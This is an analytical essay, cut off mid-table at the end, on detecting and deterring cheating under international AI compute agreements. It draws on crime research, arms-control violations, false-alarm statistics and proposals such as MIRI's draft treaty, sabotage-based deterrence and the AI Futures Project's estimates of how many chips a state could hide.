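Late detection deters cheating almost as well as early detection when the penalty is much larger than the gain. But when the gain is at least as large as the penalty, as it might be if a secret AI project could win a decisive advantage, detection that comes too late cannot deter cheating at all.

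### Evidence from crime

By the formula, a 10 per cent chance of losing nine times the gain deters as well as a 50 per cent chance of losing an amount equal to the gain. Research on crime suggests that people do not behave this way. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a National Institute of Justice summary for American policymakers, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does, and that even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. This is evidence against relying on a heavy penalty to make up for a low chance of detection.

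Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the finding further. He thinks the certainty of arrest deters people, not the severity of what follows. Durlauf and Nagin likewise find little evidence that harsher punishment deters much more crime, and substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. These sources do not independently confirm one another, since the National Institute of Justice also took its summary from an essay by Nagin. But Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reads the research similarly. He ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

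Governments differ from criminals in ways that weaken the comparison. A car thief may decide in a minute and give little thought to whether the sentence would be five years or ten. A government planning a secret weapons programme has months to decide and officials to work out the consequences, so it may take more account of a heavy penalty. The crime research is also mostly about what happens when already serious punishments become harsher, or when the police catch more people. It does not suggest that detection would deter a government that expected no penalty. Nobody could repeat these studies on arms treaties, because known violations are few and undetected ones are missing from the record.

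Still, the leaders who decide whether to cheat are people, and they may dismiss a 10 per cent risk as readily as anyone else. A leader who already wants the secret project is especially likely to believe officials who promise that nobody will find it. The evidence from crime favours doubling the chance of detection over doubling the threatened sanctions, but not strongly enough to settle the question for states.

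## What happens after a violation is found?

The deterrence threshold is calculated as if the penalty for cheating were known. In practice, a government considering cheating has to guess what its rivals would do if they found out, and they might do very little. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought debates about inspection had neglected this. In *After Detection* (1961), he argued that the risk of discovery deters a cheater only if the cheater also expects the harm from the other side's reaction to outweigh the gain from the violation.

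A government that reasons this way will plan how to handle the political reaction as well as how to hide the violation. It might prepare an innocent explanation, for example, or cheat in steps too small to be worth a crisis. Iklé thought democracies were especially vulnerable, because leaders who admit a treaty has failed must do something expensive or dangerous about it. They may prefer to doubt the evidence. If so, better satellites would help less than their designers hope, since a government that does not want to believe in a violation can always ask for more proof.

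*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four violations that are a fair test of what happens after a violation is found. Because it covers only cases in which a state had cheated, it cannot show how often fear of a response kept other states honest.

### German rearmament

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany, and they found violations from the start. In the early 1920s Britain and France responded by threatening to occupy more German territory, and Germany met most of their demands.

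Their resolve did not last. Many in Britain came to think the treaty was too harsh, and France was reluctant to act alone. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and held too many weapons. Britain and France nevertheless withdrew their troops from the northern Rhineland in early 1926, and disbanded the inspectorate a year later with most of the complaints unresolved. Just before it closed, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described his country's evasions in a speech to parliament. The Allies already knew about all of them except the secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and they took no action in response.

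Hitler renounced the military limits in the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935. Britain and France protested, and three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of the British one. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France would act only if Britain joined in, and Britain suggested leaving the matter to the League of Nations. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly, but the Allies had badly overestimated German strength.

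This case supports Iklé, with one correction. The Allies of the 1920s mostly believed their inspectors but had decided that the violations were not worth another confrontation, so more evidence would not have changed their minds.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American analysts discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction had begun. The Soviet government had expected them to find it sooner. Former Soviet officials say that it first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar would have been legal but permafrost would have made building difficult and expensive. It chose Krasnoyarsk knowing that this broke the treaty, and assumed the American government would treat the breach as a technicality. Some American defence officials suspected that it had a worse motive and chose the site because it suited a nationwide missile defence. On either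 account, the Soviet government had planned for the American reaction rather than for secrecy, as Iklé predicted.

The Soviet Union misjudged the reaction. The United States insisted that it dismantle the radar and refused every compromise. Moscow offered to stop building if the Americans stopped work on their own radars in Greenland and Britain. Later it offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty, and then to turn the site into an international centre for space research. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the following month his foreign minister publicly called it a clear violation.

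So a democracy accepted the evidence and kept up its demand for six years under two presidents, which counts against Iklé. But it imposed hardly any penalty. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing.

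Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and some to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and tighter control of his military. The two are hard to separate, because American pressure achieved nothing before Gorbachev came to power, and he defended the radar for four years before giving it up. Washington also had time to wait, because the radar was unfinished and demolishing it would remove any advantage it offered.

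### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In its first declaration that month, Iraq admitted to having some chemical weapons and 53 missiles but denied having any nuclear or biological programme. By August the Council had found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations. It kept economic sanctions in place, which mostly harmed ordinary Iraqis. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and revealed how large the nuclear effort had been.

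Iraq worked hard to shape the political reaction to its violations, which fits Iklé's account of a cheater who manages its accusers. It reportedly used bribes and commercial favours to win support on the Security Council, especially from Russia and France. Inspections stopped in late 1998, and American and British bombing that December did not restore them. When the Council voted a year later to create a new inspectorate, China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

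The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, convinced that it still had large stocks of banned weapons. They then discovered that Iraq had probably destroyed most of them soon after the 1991 war, without letting inspectors verify the destruction, which was itself a violation. Iklé had worried that democracies would find reasons to doubt good evidence of cheating, but here two democracies trusted bad evidence too much. Their response was far more destructive than the remaining violation could justify.

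### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, and began violating its commitments at once. The IAEA demanded a special inspection after member states gave it intelligence about undeclared plutonium. The crisis ended in October 1994, when the United States agreed to provide energy and economic aid in exchange for compliance. In 2002 the United States learned that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003.

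Talks among six countries produced a similar deal in September 2005. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 13 months later. The United States offered further concessions, while the Security Council imposed sanctions that North Korea ignored. In April 2009 North Korea announced that it was no longer bound by any agreement, and the next month it tested a second weapon.

Washington did not doubt the evidence in 1992 or 2002, so this case does not support Iklé's point about democracies. It strongly supports his broader argument that detection achieves little without a good response. The American options were sanctions that were too weak and military action that could have started a war in South Korea. Koch and colleagues blame Washington for moving from threats to inducements, and say that North Korea compromised only when it felt militarily threatened. They may be right, but a threat of war works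 only as long as the other side believes it.

Koch and colleagues think the best explanation for these outcomes is how much each side cared. In Germany, Iraq and North Korea, the violator usually had more at stake than the governments trying to stop it. In the dispute over Krasnoyarsk, the two sides began about equally determined, but American resolve lasted longer. For AI agreements, this suggests asking whether the victims of a violation would care enough to act, a question Iklé's argument leaves out.

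### Sanctions and force in a draft AI agreement

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, describes enforcement in unusual detail. Scher and colleagues give a suspected government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser can then ask an executive council, initially the United States and China, to order an inspection. The suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the order. If the council finds a violation, it can require the violator to surrender chips, or it can call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

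Koch and colleagues recommend that governments decide on their responses before they sign anything, and this draft specifies them. But the council orders inspections by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries whose cheating would matter most, could each block an inspection on its own territory. They could apparently block a finding of violation too. An accuser would then have to rely on its own trade restrictions or on force.

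The draft allows a member to use force without the council's prior approval, a threat that is believable against a small country but much less so against China or the United States. The precedents for such force include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and Koch and colleagues consider the 1998 bombing counterproductive. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might well decide that the action was not justified.

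The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but still too long for some violations. A banned training run that took a month on 1,000 chips would leave time for an explanation and an inspection, but on 10,000 chips it could finish before the explanation was due. Sanctions are even slower, and had been in force against Iraq for five years when Kamel defected.

Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the files to a hidden disk, and neither sanctions nor air strikes are certain to reach every copy. Scher and colleagues make a related argument that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control the running as well as the training of models, which would take more intrusive monitoring. Enforcement could still remove part of the violator's gain. Models need chips to run, so a violator that lost most of its chips could run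 fewer copies. That would help if its advantage depended on millions of copies doing research or running factories, but not if a few copies had already designed a weapon.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no council or treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly degrading its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

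Their best answer to Iklé is that the stakes are higher. A rival that succeeded in building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could threaten other states' survival, and a rival that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Governments that believed this would have a much stronger motive to act than Britain had in 1926. But they would have to believe it before the system existed, based on intelligence about a training run. Leaders who feared a war would have a strong incentive to decide that the project was probably ordinary, so Iklé's problem could return when they had to choose whether to act.

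Sabotage could work faster than sanctions if a state had prepared it in advance, perhaps by gaining access to the rival's computers. It has to work before training ends, because wrecking a data centre does not erase a model that has already been copied elsewhere. After that, the saboteur, like MIRI's council, could reduce the number of chips but not recover the copies.

Sabotage is also a fairly light penalty for a cheater with much to gain. If it destroys a secret project and nothing else follows, the cheater loses roughly what the project cost. If success would be worth nine times that cost, the chance of timely sabotage would have to exceed 90 per cent to deter the attempt. A lower chance might still stop many projects, but it would not deter governments from starting them.

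The threat therefore depends heavily on observing rivals reliably. A state cannot sabotage a data centre it has not found, or time an attack well without knowing how far the training has progressed. If it mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, it may attack a country that has done nothing wrong. So MAIM requires much of the information that an agreement's inspectors would collect, but does not necessarily give anyone the right to collect it.

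To address this difficulty, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use espionage to detect threatening projects. They also list transparency into data centres among the measures that would keep MAIM stable, along with clearly communicated steps of escalation and sites far from cities. They class the surveillance of rival projects as a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no purely technical solution. Their reply is reasonable for declared data centres, but in making it they concede that deterrence by sabotage needs verification. And a government that expects sabotage has a good reason to refuse transparency, since whatever helps a rival judge its data centres also helps the rival attack them.

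### Computers within a rival's reach

Another approach is to make the penalty easier to carry out. In Plan A (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, proposes placing new computers where their owner's rival could disable or seize them if the agreement broke down.

Scher and colleagues mention several variants that they leave out of their draft. Countries could put important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. All of these address a weakness in the draft, which requires a departing country to give up its chips or disable them during a 12-month notice period. A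 country leaving to build a banned system is unlikely to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning.

Such threats are more believable than threats of air strikes because they are less dangerous to carry out. Seizing computers in a third country does not require attacking a nuclear power's territory, and refusing to renew a licence requires no attack. This partly answers Iklé's concern, since a hesitant government would have less to fear from acting on its evidence, though it could still choose to doubt the evidence and renew the licence. A switch could work within minutes, and a seizure perhaps within days if troops or police were already nearby.

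The same ease is also dangerous because a government could use the switch when there has been no violation, such as in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. A country whose hospitals and banks depended on those chips could be blackmailed. Governments might accept this risk if each had similar leverage over the other, but a country with many more chips abroad than its rival would have more to lose. A third country hosting the computers would also gain leverage over both rivals, and might refuse to hand the computers over.

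An off switch cannot recover a model that the violator has already copied. It can deny the violator the new computers it would need to run the model widely or train a successor, and that penalty grows as new chips make up more of the world's computing power. But the switch does not affect older chips that a government hid before the agreement began. If those chips were enough to train the model and run as many copies as the violator needed, the violator could lose every computer its rival can reach and still benefit from the violation.

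## How many false alarms can an agreement bear?

Few violations are as obvious as the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A government may have only a strange instrument reading or a refugee's story, and must decide whether it justifies an accusation. It can catch more cheating by treating weaker evidence as an alarm, but it will then suspect more honest parties too.

### One instrument, two kinds of error

In the earlier example, inspectors who checked 299 of 100,000 declared AI chips had a 95 per cent chance of discovering that the operator had secretly moved 1,000 of them. But honest operators lose track of chips too, for example when a technician throws away a burnt-out chip without recording it. If an honest site of this size cannot account for 100 chips (an invented figure), the inspectors have to decide how many missing chips should trigger an alarm.

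| Missing chips needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the diversion | Chance of a false alarm at an honest site |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 96% | 26% |
| Two or more | 84% | 4% |
| Three or more | 64% | 0.4% |

(The cheating site is missing 1,100 chips, because it has lost 100 honestly as well.)

Plotting the second column against the third for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the inspectors to another point on the same curve, so with 299 checks they cannot combine the detection probability in the first row with the false-alarm rate in the third row.

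To detect diversion reliably with few false alarms, inspectors need more information. If they checked 1,000 chips and raised the alarm at five missing, they would catch the diversion about 98 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. Better records would also help. If honest sites could account for all but 10 of their chips, inspectors could go back to 299 checks and raise the alarm at the first missing chip, with a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. A rule about how operators record broken chips could help as much as doubling the number of checks.

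### What an alarm is worth

When cheating is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of violations, has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and is applied to 1,000 parties, 5 per cent of whom are cheating. It catches 45 of the 50 cheats and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 honest parties. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are true.

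Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would hardly change this, as only 34 per cent of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent instead would raise that figure to 83 per cent. A government that already detects most violations and wants others to believe its accusations should therefore reduce false alarms first.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of sites grows. If a verifier monitors 100 data centres, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. At 5 per cent, the IAEA's upper limit in 2001, it would be over 99 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that someone is cheating at one of the sites, and monitoring would detect it 90 per cent of the time, then even at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate only about 4 per cent of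 alarms would be true.

Whether an agreement can bear one false alarm a year depends on what follows an alarm. The parties could probably tolerate a false alarm every month if each led only to a confidential phone call, but one a decade might be too many if it led to sanctions or sabotage.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with fungal toxins for use as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 treaty banning biological and toxin weapons. Hmong refugees, from a highland people who had fought on the American side in Laos, had described aircraft spraying a yellow rain that sickened and killed people. They had handed in leaves with yellow spots, and a University of Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins in some of the samples.

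In January 1982 a British military scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials replied that the attackers had added pollen to keep the toxin in the victims' lungs. One analyst called it "a very clever, clever mixture". Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, offer a simpler explanation: the spots were bee droppings. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two colleagues watched wild honeybees, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

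The laboratory evidence also failed. American and British defence laboratories could not find the toxins, even in samples in which Minnesota had reported them. An American military intelligence report of 1987 listed 24 positive results among 146 control subjects, who were not thought to be victims. That is a false-alarm rate of about 16 per cent, enough to explain about 13 of the 30 or so positive samples from alleged victims. The rest are doubtful too, because the other laboratories confirmed none of Minnesota's findings.

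The first interviewers asked refugees about their health before "this incident" and where they were when it happened, which assumed there had been one. When a more careful American team went back, a man who had claimed to have seen attacks said he had only heard about them.

Laos and Vietnam refused to admit UN investigators, who concluded in 1982 that they could neither confirm the accusation nor dismiss it. Tucker still considered the matter open in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001). Defenders of the accusation had argued that the toxins could have broken down before the later tests, and that the refugees' reports matched intelligence about military operations. Meselson and Robinson consider the accusation discredited, though they report that the United States never withdrew it. Meselson had a stake in the dispute because he helped develop the bee explanation, but declassified telegrams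 from the American team support him.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably tested a weapon there, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador.

*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a front-page Washington Post story, reconstructed the mistake. Within about an hour, computers at an international monitoring centre had placed the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the island. But satellite photographs had shown Russian technicians lowering equipment into the ground, much as they had before earlier tests. According to one Pentagon official, this had left American analysts "spring-loaded" to see an explosion. The analysts discarded the signals from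 two of the stations and decided that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert omitted this doubt and, through an error that nobody could explain, gave the coordinates of an old Russian test.

Tucker complains that policymakers tend to ignore the caveats in intelligence reports. In this case the policymakers never received the caveat.

Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, but the analysts did not begin to back down until early September. On 4 November the CIA (1997) announced that the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear, though it would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Many seismologists had already concluded that it was a small earthquake. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* cites an aftershock in the same place a few hours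 later. Russia said the activity on the island consisted of experiments that involved no nuclear fission, similar to those the United States was carrying out in Nevada.

The monitoring network's analysts were expected to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. Even if they wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, they would raise 20 false alarms a year.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

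By late 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, in breach of its 1994 deal with the United States. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, advised inspecting the site before drawing conclusions. He knew that the country put many kinds of facilities underground.

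North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. It eventually received 600,000 tons of food, worth about the same amount, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The United States insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association. Either way, paying for access sets a bad precedent because it gives a poor government a reason to dig more suspicious tunnels.

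Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999 and found a large, empty and unfinished tunnel complex. They judged it unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their report. The complex was unchanged on a second visit a year later.

This is the only one of the three suspicions that an inspection settled, and the question it settled was narrow. The U.S. State Department said that construction had not reached the stage for installing nuclear equipment, so the empty tunnels were weak evidence of what the builders had intended. Critics added that North Korea could still convert the site later. The visits also could not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country, where secret uranium enrichment came to light in 2002.

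### Doubtful signals from data centres

Monitoring AI would produce plenty of ambiguous evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that a verifier could estimate a data centre's computing from its electricity supply, but warn that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. The estimate also depends on how efficiently the operator uses its chips. Suppose 100,000 chips draw enough power to run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, but the declared jobs account for only 35 per cent. Over a year, the difference comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, or 40 times the estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. A secret training run could explain the difference, but so could badly written software that wastes electricity.

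Chip records can also raise false alarms. Wasil and colleagues say that a surge in chip imports far beyond a region's known needs would indicate a violation, but the cause could be a company stocking up before a new tariff.

If inspectors rerun a declared job and get a different answer, the operator may have lied about it. Baker and colleagues list six innocent causes of a mismatch, including deliberate randomness in the software and differences in the order in which computers add numbers, which change the rounding. They think fairly simple methods could remove each cause, such as fixing the random choices and the rounding rules in advance. That would reduce false alarms without making the test less sensitive to lies.

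One of these causes has a measured rate. The studies they cite found up to one or 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If each of 100,000 chips counts as a device, the site could expect up to about one error a year on the lower figure and 26 on the higher. Running the calculation again would expose nearly all of them. (The studies date from 2011 and 2015, so they may be a poor guide to current AI chips.)

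An error rate for a complete monitoring system is much harder to obtain, because it requires working equipment. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues reported that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. They assessed detection and false alarms for each method by thinking through how it might fail, with some rough calculations. They list predicting an AI job's power draw as an open problem, which a verifier would have to solve before stating a false-alarm rate for power monitoring. They call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence unclear.

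Software that classifies jobs as training or something else should be easier to test. Running it on ordinary customers' work would give a reasonable estimate of its false-alarm rate, but a much worse one of its detection probability, because ordinary customers do not disguise their jobs. To measure the detection probability, someone has to hire skilled people to try to cheat the system.

### Screening first, then asking

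A verifier can tolerate a high false-alarm rate if an alarm only leads to a second, more careful test. In the example with 1,000 cases, the first test produced 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. Suppose a closer investigation of those 140 confirms 90 per cent of the real violations and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the honest parties. It would lead to about 45 accusations, about 40 of them correct.

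The second test also clears four or five of the cheats, so overall detection falls from 90 to 81 per cent. The verifier can recover most of that loss by making the first test more sensitive. If that test caught 98 per cent of violations and its false-alarm rate rose to 24 per cent, overall detection would be 88 per cent. But the verifier would have to investigate 277 cases instead of 140, so the first test has to be cheap and the investigation has to be tolerable for honest operators.

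Baker and colleagues describe how such an investigation could escalate. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission like the one the United States and the Soviet Union used. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier concentrates on the suspicious site, taking more random samples and assigning more analysts. This is a nuisance for the operator, so honest operators have a reason to keep their records tidy.

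The next step is more intrusive checks. In arms control, "managed access" means that the host admits inspectors but may shield anything unrelated to the suspicion. An AI agreement could limit access to data in a similar way. Routine tests might report only whether a job complied, and an investigation could require more detail, though Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm. As a last step, the verifier's staff could read the operator's code, which would end confidentiality.

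In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off its computers during the investigation. With one false alarm a year among 100 equal sites, pausing the suspect site for a week would reduce the sites' total computing that year by about 0.02 per cent. Pausing all 100 for a week would reduce it by about 2 per cent, so negotiators should care a great deal about how many sites a pause covers. A pause also would not affect chips that the verifier has not found.

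A more serious response to a suspected violation should require stronger evidence. Tucker suggests that evidence making a violation more likely than not may be enough for a public expression of concern or a demand for inspection, but that sanctions need evidence close to the standard of a criminal trial. An alarm that is right 32 per cent of the time would meet neither standard, but it is a good reason to ask a question in private.

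In August 1998, after the bombings of two American embassies in Africa, the Clinton administration destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. It alleged that the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX for the group behind the bombings. The public evidence was one soil sample from near the factory, with no second test. Tucker points out that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result and that nobody had taken control samples to rule out, for example, a pesticide.

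### When more layers help

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison describes missed violations well, but false alarms also accumulate as the verifier adds methods. Suppose it has three independent methods, each with a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the verifier acts when any method raises an alarm, it detects 94 per cent of violations, but its false-alarm rate is 14 per cent. If it waits for alarms from at least two methods, it detects 65 per cent of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, which is better on both measures than a single method.

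These gains disappear if the methods all fail for the same reason. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A crashed training job could disturb both the traffic and the power draw, so those two layers might raise the same false alarm. An employee who knew about the crash would be less likely to make that mistake. But employees might invent violations for money, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only for independently confirmed claims.

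The 400 or so alleged yellow rain attacks listed in American reports were weaker evidence than they looked, because many of the witnesses lived in the same camps and had heard the same rumours, and early interviewers had asked leading questions. In 1997 the analysts who interpreted the seismic signals already knew about the suspicious photographs, so the seismic finding was not independent confirmation. Asking each group of analysts to record a judgement before it sees the others' evidence would be a simple precaution.

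### Explaining a true alarm away

A careful procedure for handling alarms also gives officials more opportunities to dismiss a true one. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an advocacy essay about the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that people must ultimately interpret the results of every monitoring instrument. Someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the computing records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and people under pressure may choose the convenient answer. In 1961, Iklé made much the same argument about democracies.

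In the disputes over yellow rain and Novaya Zemlya, American officials made the opposite mistake and kept suspecting a violation after the evidence for it had weakened. But they were suspecting a rival and had little to lose by doing so. Officials who had just signed an agreement and wanted it to succeed would have more reason to look for an innocent explanation, as the Allies' treatment of Germany in the 1920s suggests.

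False alarms make this worse. If only 4 per cent of alarms are true, an official who dismisses every alarm will be right 96 per cent of the time and will look sensible until one turns out to be true. The essay's remedy is a code of conduct that commits officials to telling the truth and admitting mistakes, but that would do little to restrain someone who sincerely believes the innocent explanation.

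Fixed triggers would probably help more. The parties could agree in advance that any discrepancy above a certain size automatically leads to an inspection, so nobody has to make an accusation to start one. MIRI's draft lacks this protection, because its council orders inspections by consensus. But a cheater who knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. Baker and colleagues propose deterring a series of small ambiguous violations with partial penalties, and the verifier could also add up small discrepancies over a year. Either measure would penalise some honest operators with untidy records.

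## How large would a hidden AI project have to be to matter, and would it be found in time?

To set an automatic trigger for inspections, governments have to decide how much missing computing power would matter. Nitze's test, whether the other side would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond, also works for AI. But governments need more than a count of hidden chips to apply it, because chips become dangerous only after they have spent some time training or running a model.

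### Size and time

The lawful frontier is the compute that leading developers use openly under the agreement. A covert project's compute, relative to this frontier, largely determines the time *T* it would need to reach a dangerous capability, such as an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Other governments would need time *R* to respond after discovering the project.

If the agreement has to last for *A* years, a hidden project is significant when the time it would take, *T*, is shorter than *A*. If the other governments need *R* years to respond, they have to find it before *T* − *R*. Suppose an agreement has to last 11 years and governments need a year to respond. They can ignore a project that would take 15 years, unless they later extend the agreement. They have to find a ten-year project within nine years and a four-year project within three. If they have a 20 per cent chance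 of detecting a project each year, independent of other years, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding the ten-year project in time but only a 49 per cent chance of finding the four-year project in time.

Whether a hidden project is dangerous also depends on the chips and models everyone else has. If lawful developers run millions of copies of an excellent model, a rival with 100,000 hidden chips and a model of similar quality gains little. If governments have dismantled the factories that make AI chips, as some critics of the AI Futures Project would prefer, the same 100,000 chips might make their owner the strongest AI power in the world. A stricter agreement can therefore make the same violation more significant, much as Wiesner thought smaller arsenals made hidden missiles matter more.

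### How many chips could a state hide?

The fullest estimate comes from Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in July 2026. In the group's year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Until then, they let AI companies keep improving their models, but only in data centres that both governments can monitor.

Before that can work, they have to find the chips that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how. It is a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text but does not speak for the group. Most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the chip factories would ensure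 that every new chip went to a monitored site. Alexander reports that the group expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by diverting chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the Chinese effort starts a year before the deal, and that both it and American enforcement are competent. The group sees an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies within this range.

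Other figures from the discussion of the plan look inconsistent at first, but they mostly describe different points in this range. The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. The scenario has about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029, which makes it possible to put all the figures on one scale:

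| Figure | Share of world AI compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| What is left if investigators find 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore close to a pessimistic estimate of what investigators would find, and the figure of 500,000 chips is a fairly optimistic estimate of what they would miss. The two estimates differ by a factor of six.

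Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips under monitoring. That doesn't follow from the supplement's range, which is a share of the world's compute. If China owned 15 per cent of the world's compute (an invented figure), 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would be over 9 per cent of China's, and the United States could have located only about 91 per cent of Chinese chips.

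The assumption of one year's preparation may also be optimistic. China's Ministry of State Security is running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips despite American export controls, according to HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, which relays a New York Times report. A special team answers directly to the minister. A government that already has people skilled at moving chips without records would not need to start from nothing a year before a deal, although evading export controls differs from hiding chips from a treaty partner, and most of the chips may end up in ordinary commercial data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of chips with no known owner, hundreds of thousands to millions, is also about as large as the stock that the AI Futures Project worries about.

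Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, admits in the *Plan A* list of further research, published a day after the scenario, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could considerably improve the estimate and uncover more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

### Why the estimate runs to more than a decade

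Alexander reports that the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) and gain a decisive advantage. It would take that long mainly because the project would be short of compute. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so a project with 500,000 has about a two-hundredth of the lawful researchers' compute.

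How much this slows the project depends on how research speed responds to compute, which nobody knows well. Suppose that the lawful frontier, if governments allowed it, could get from its level at the time of the deal to a dangerous capability in one year:

| Hidden stock | Speed proportional to compute | Speed rises with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
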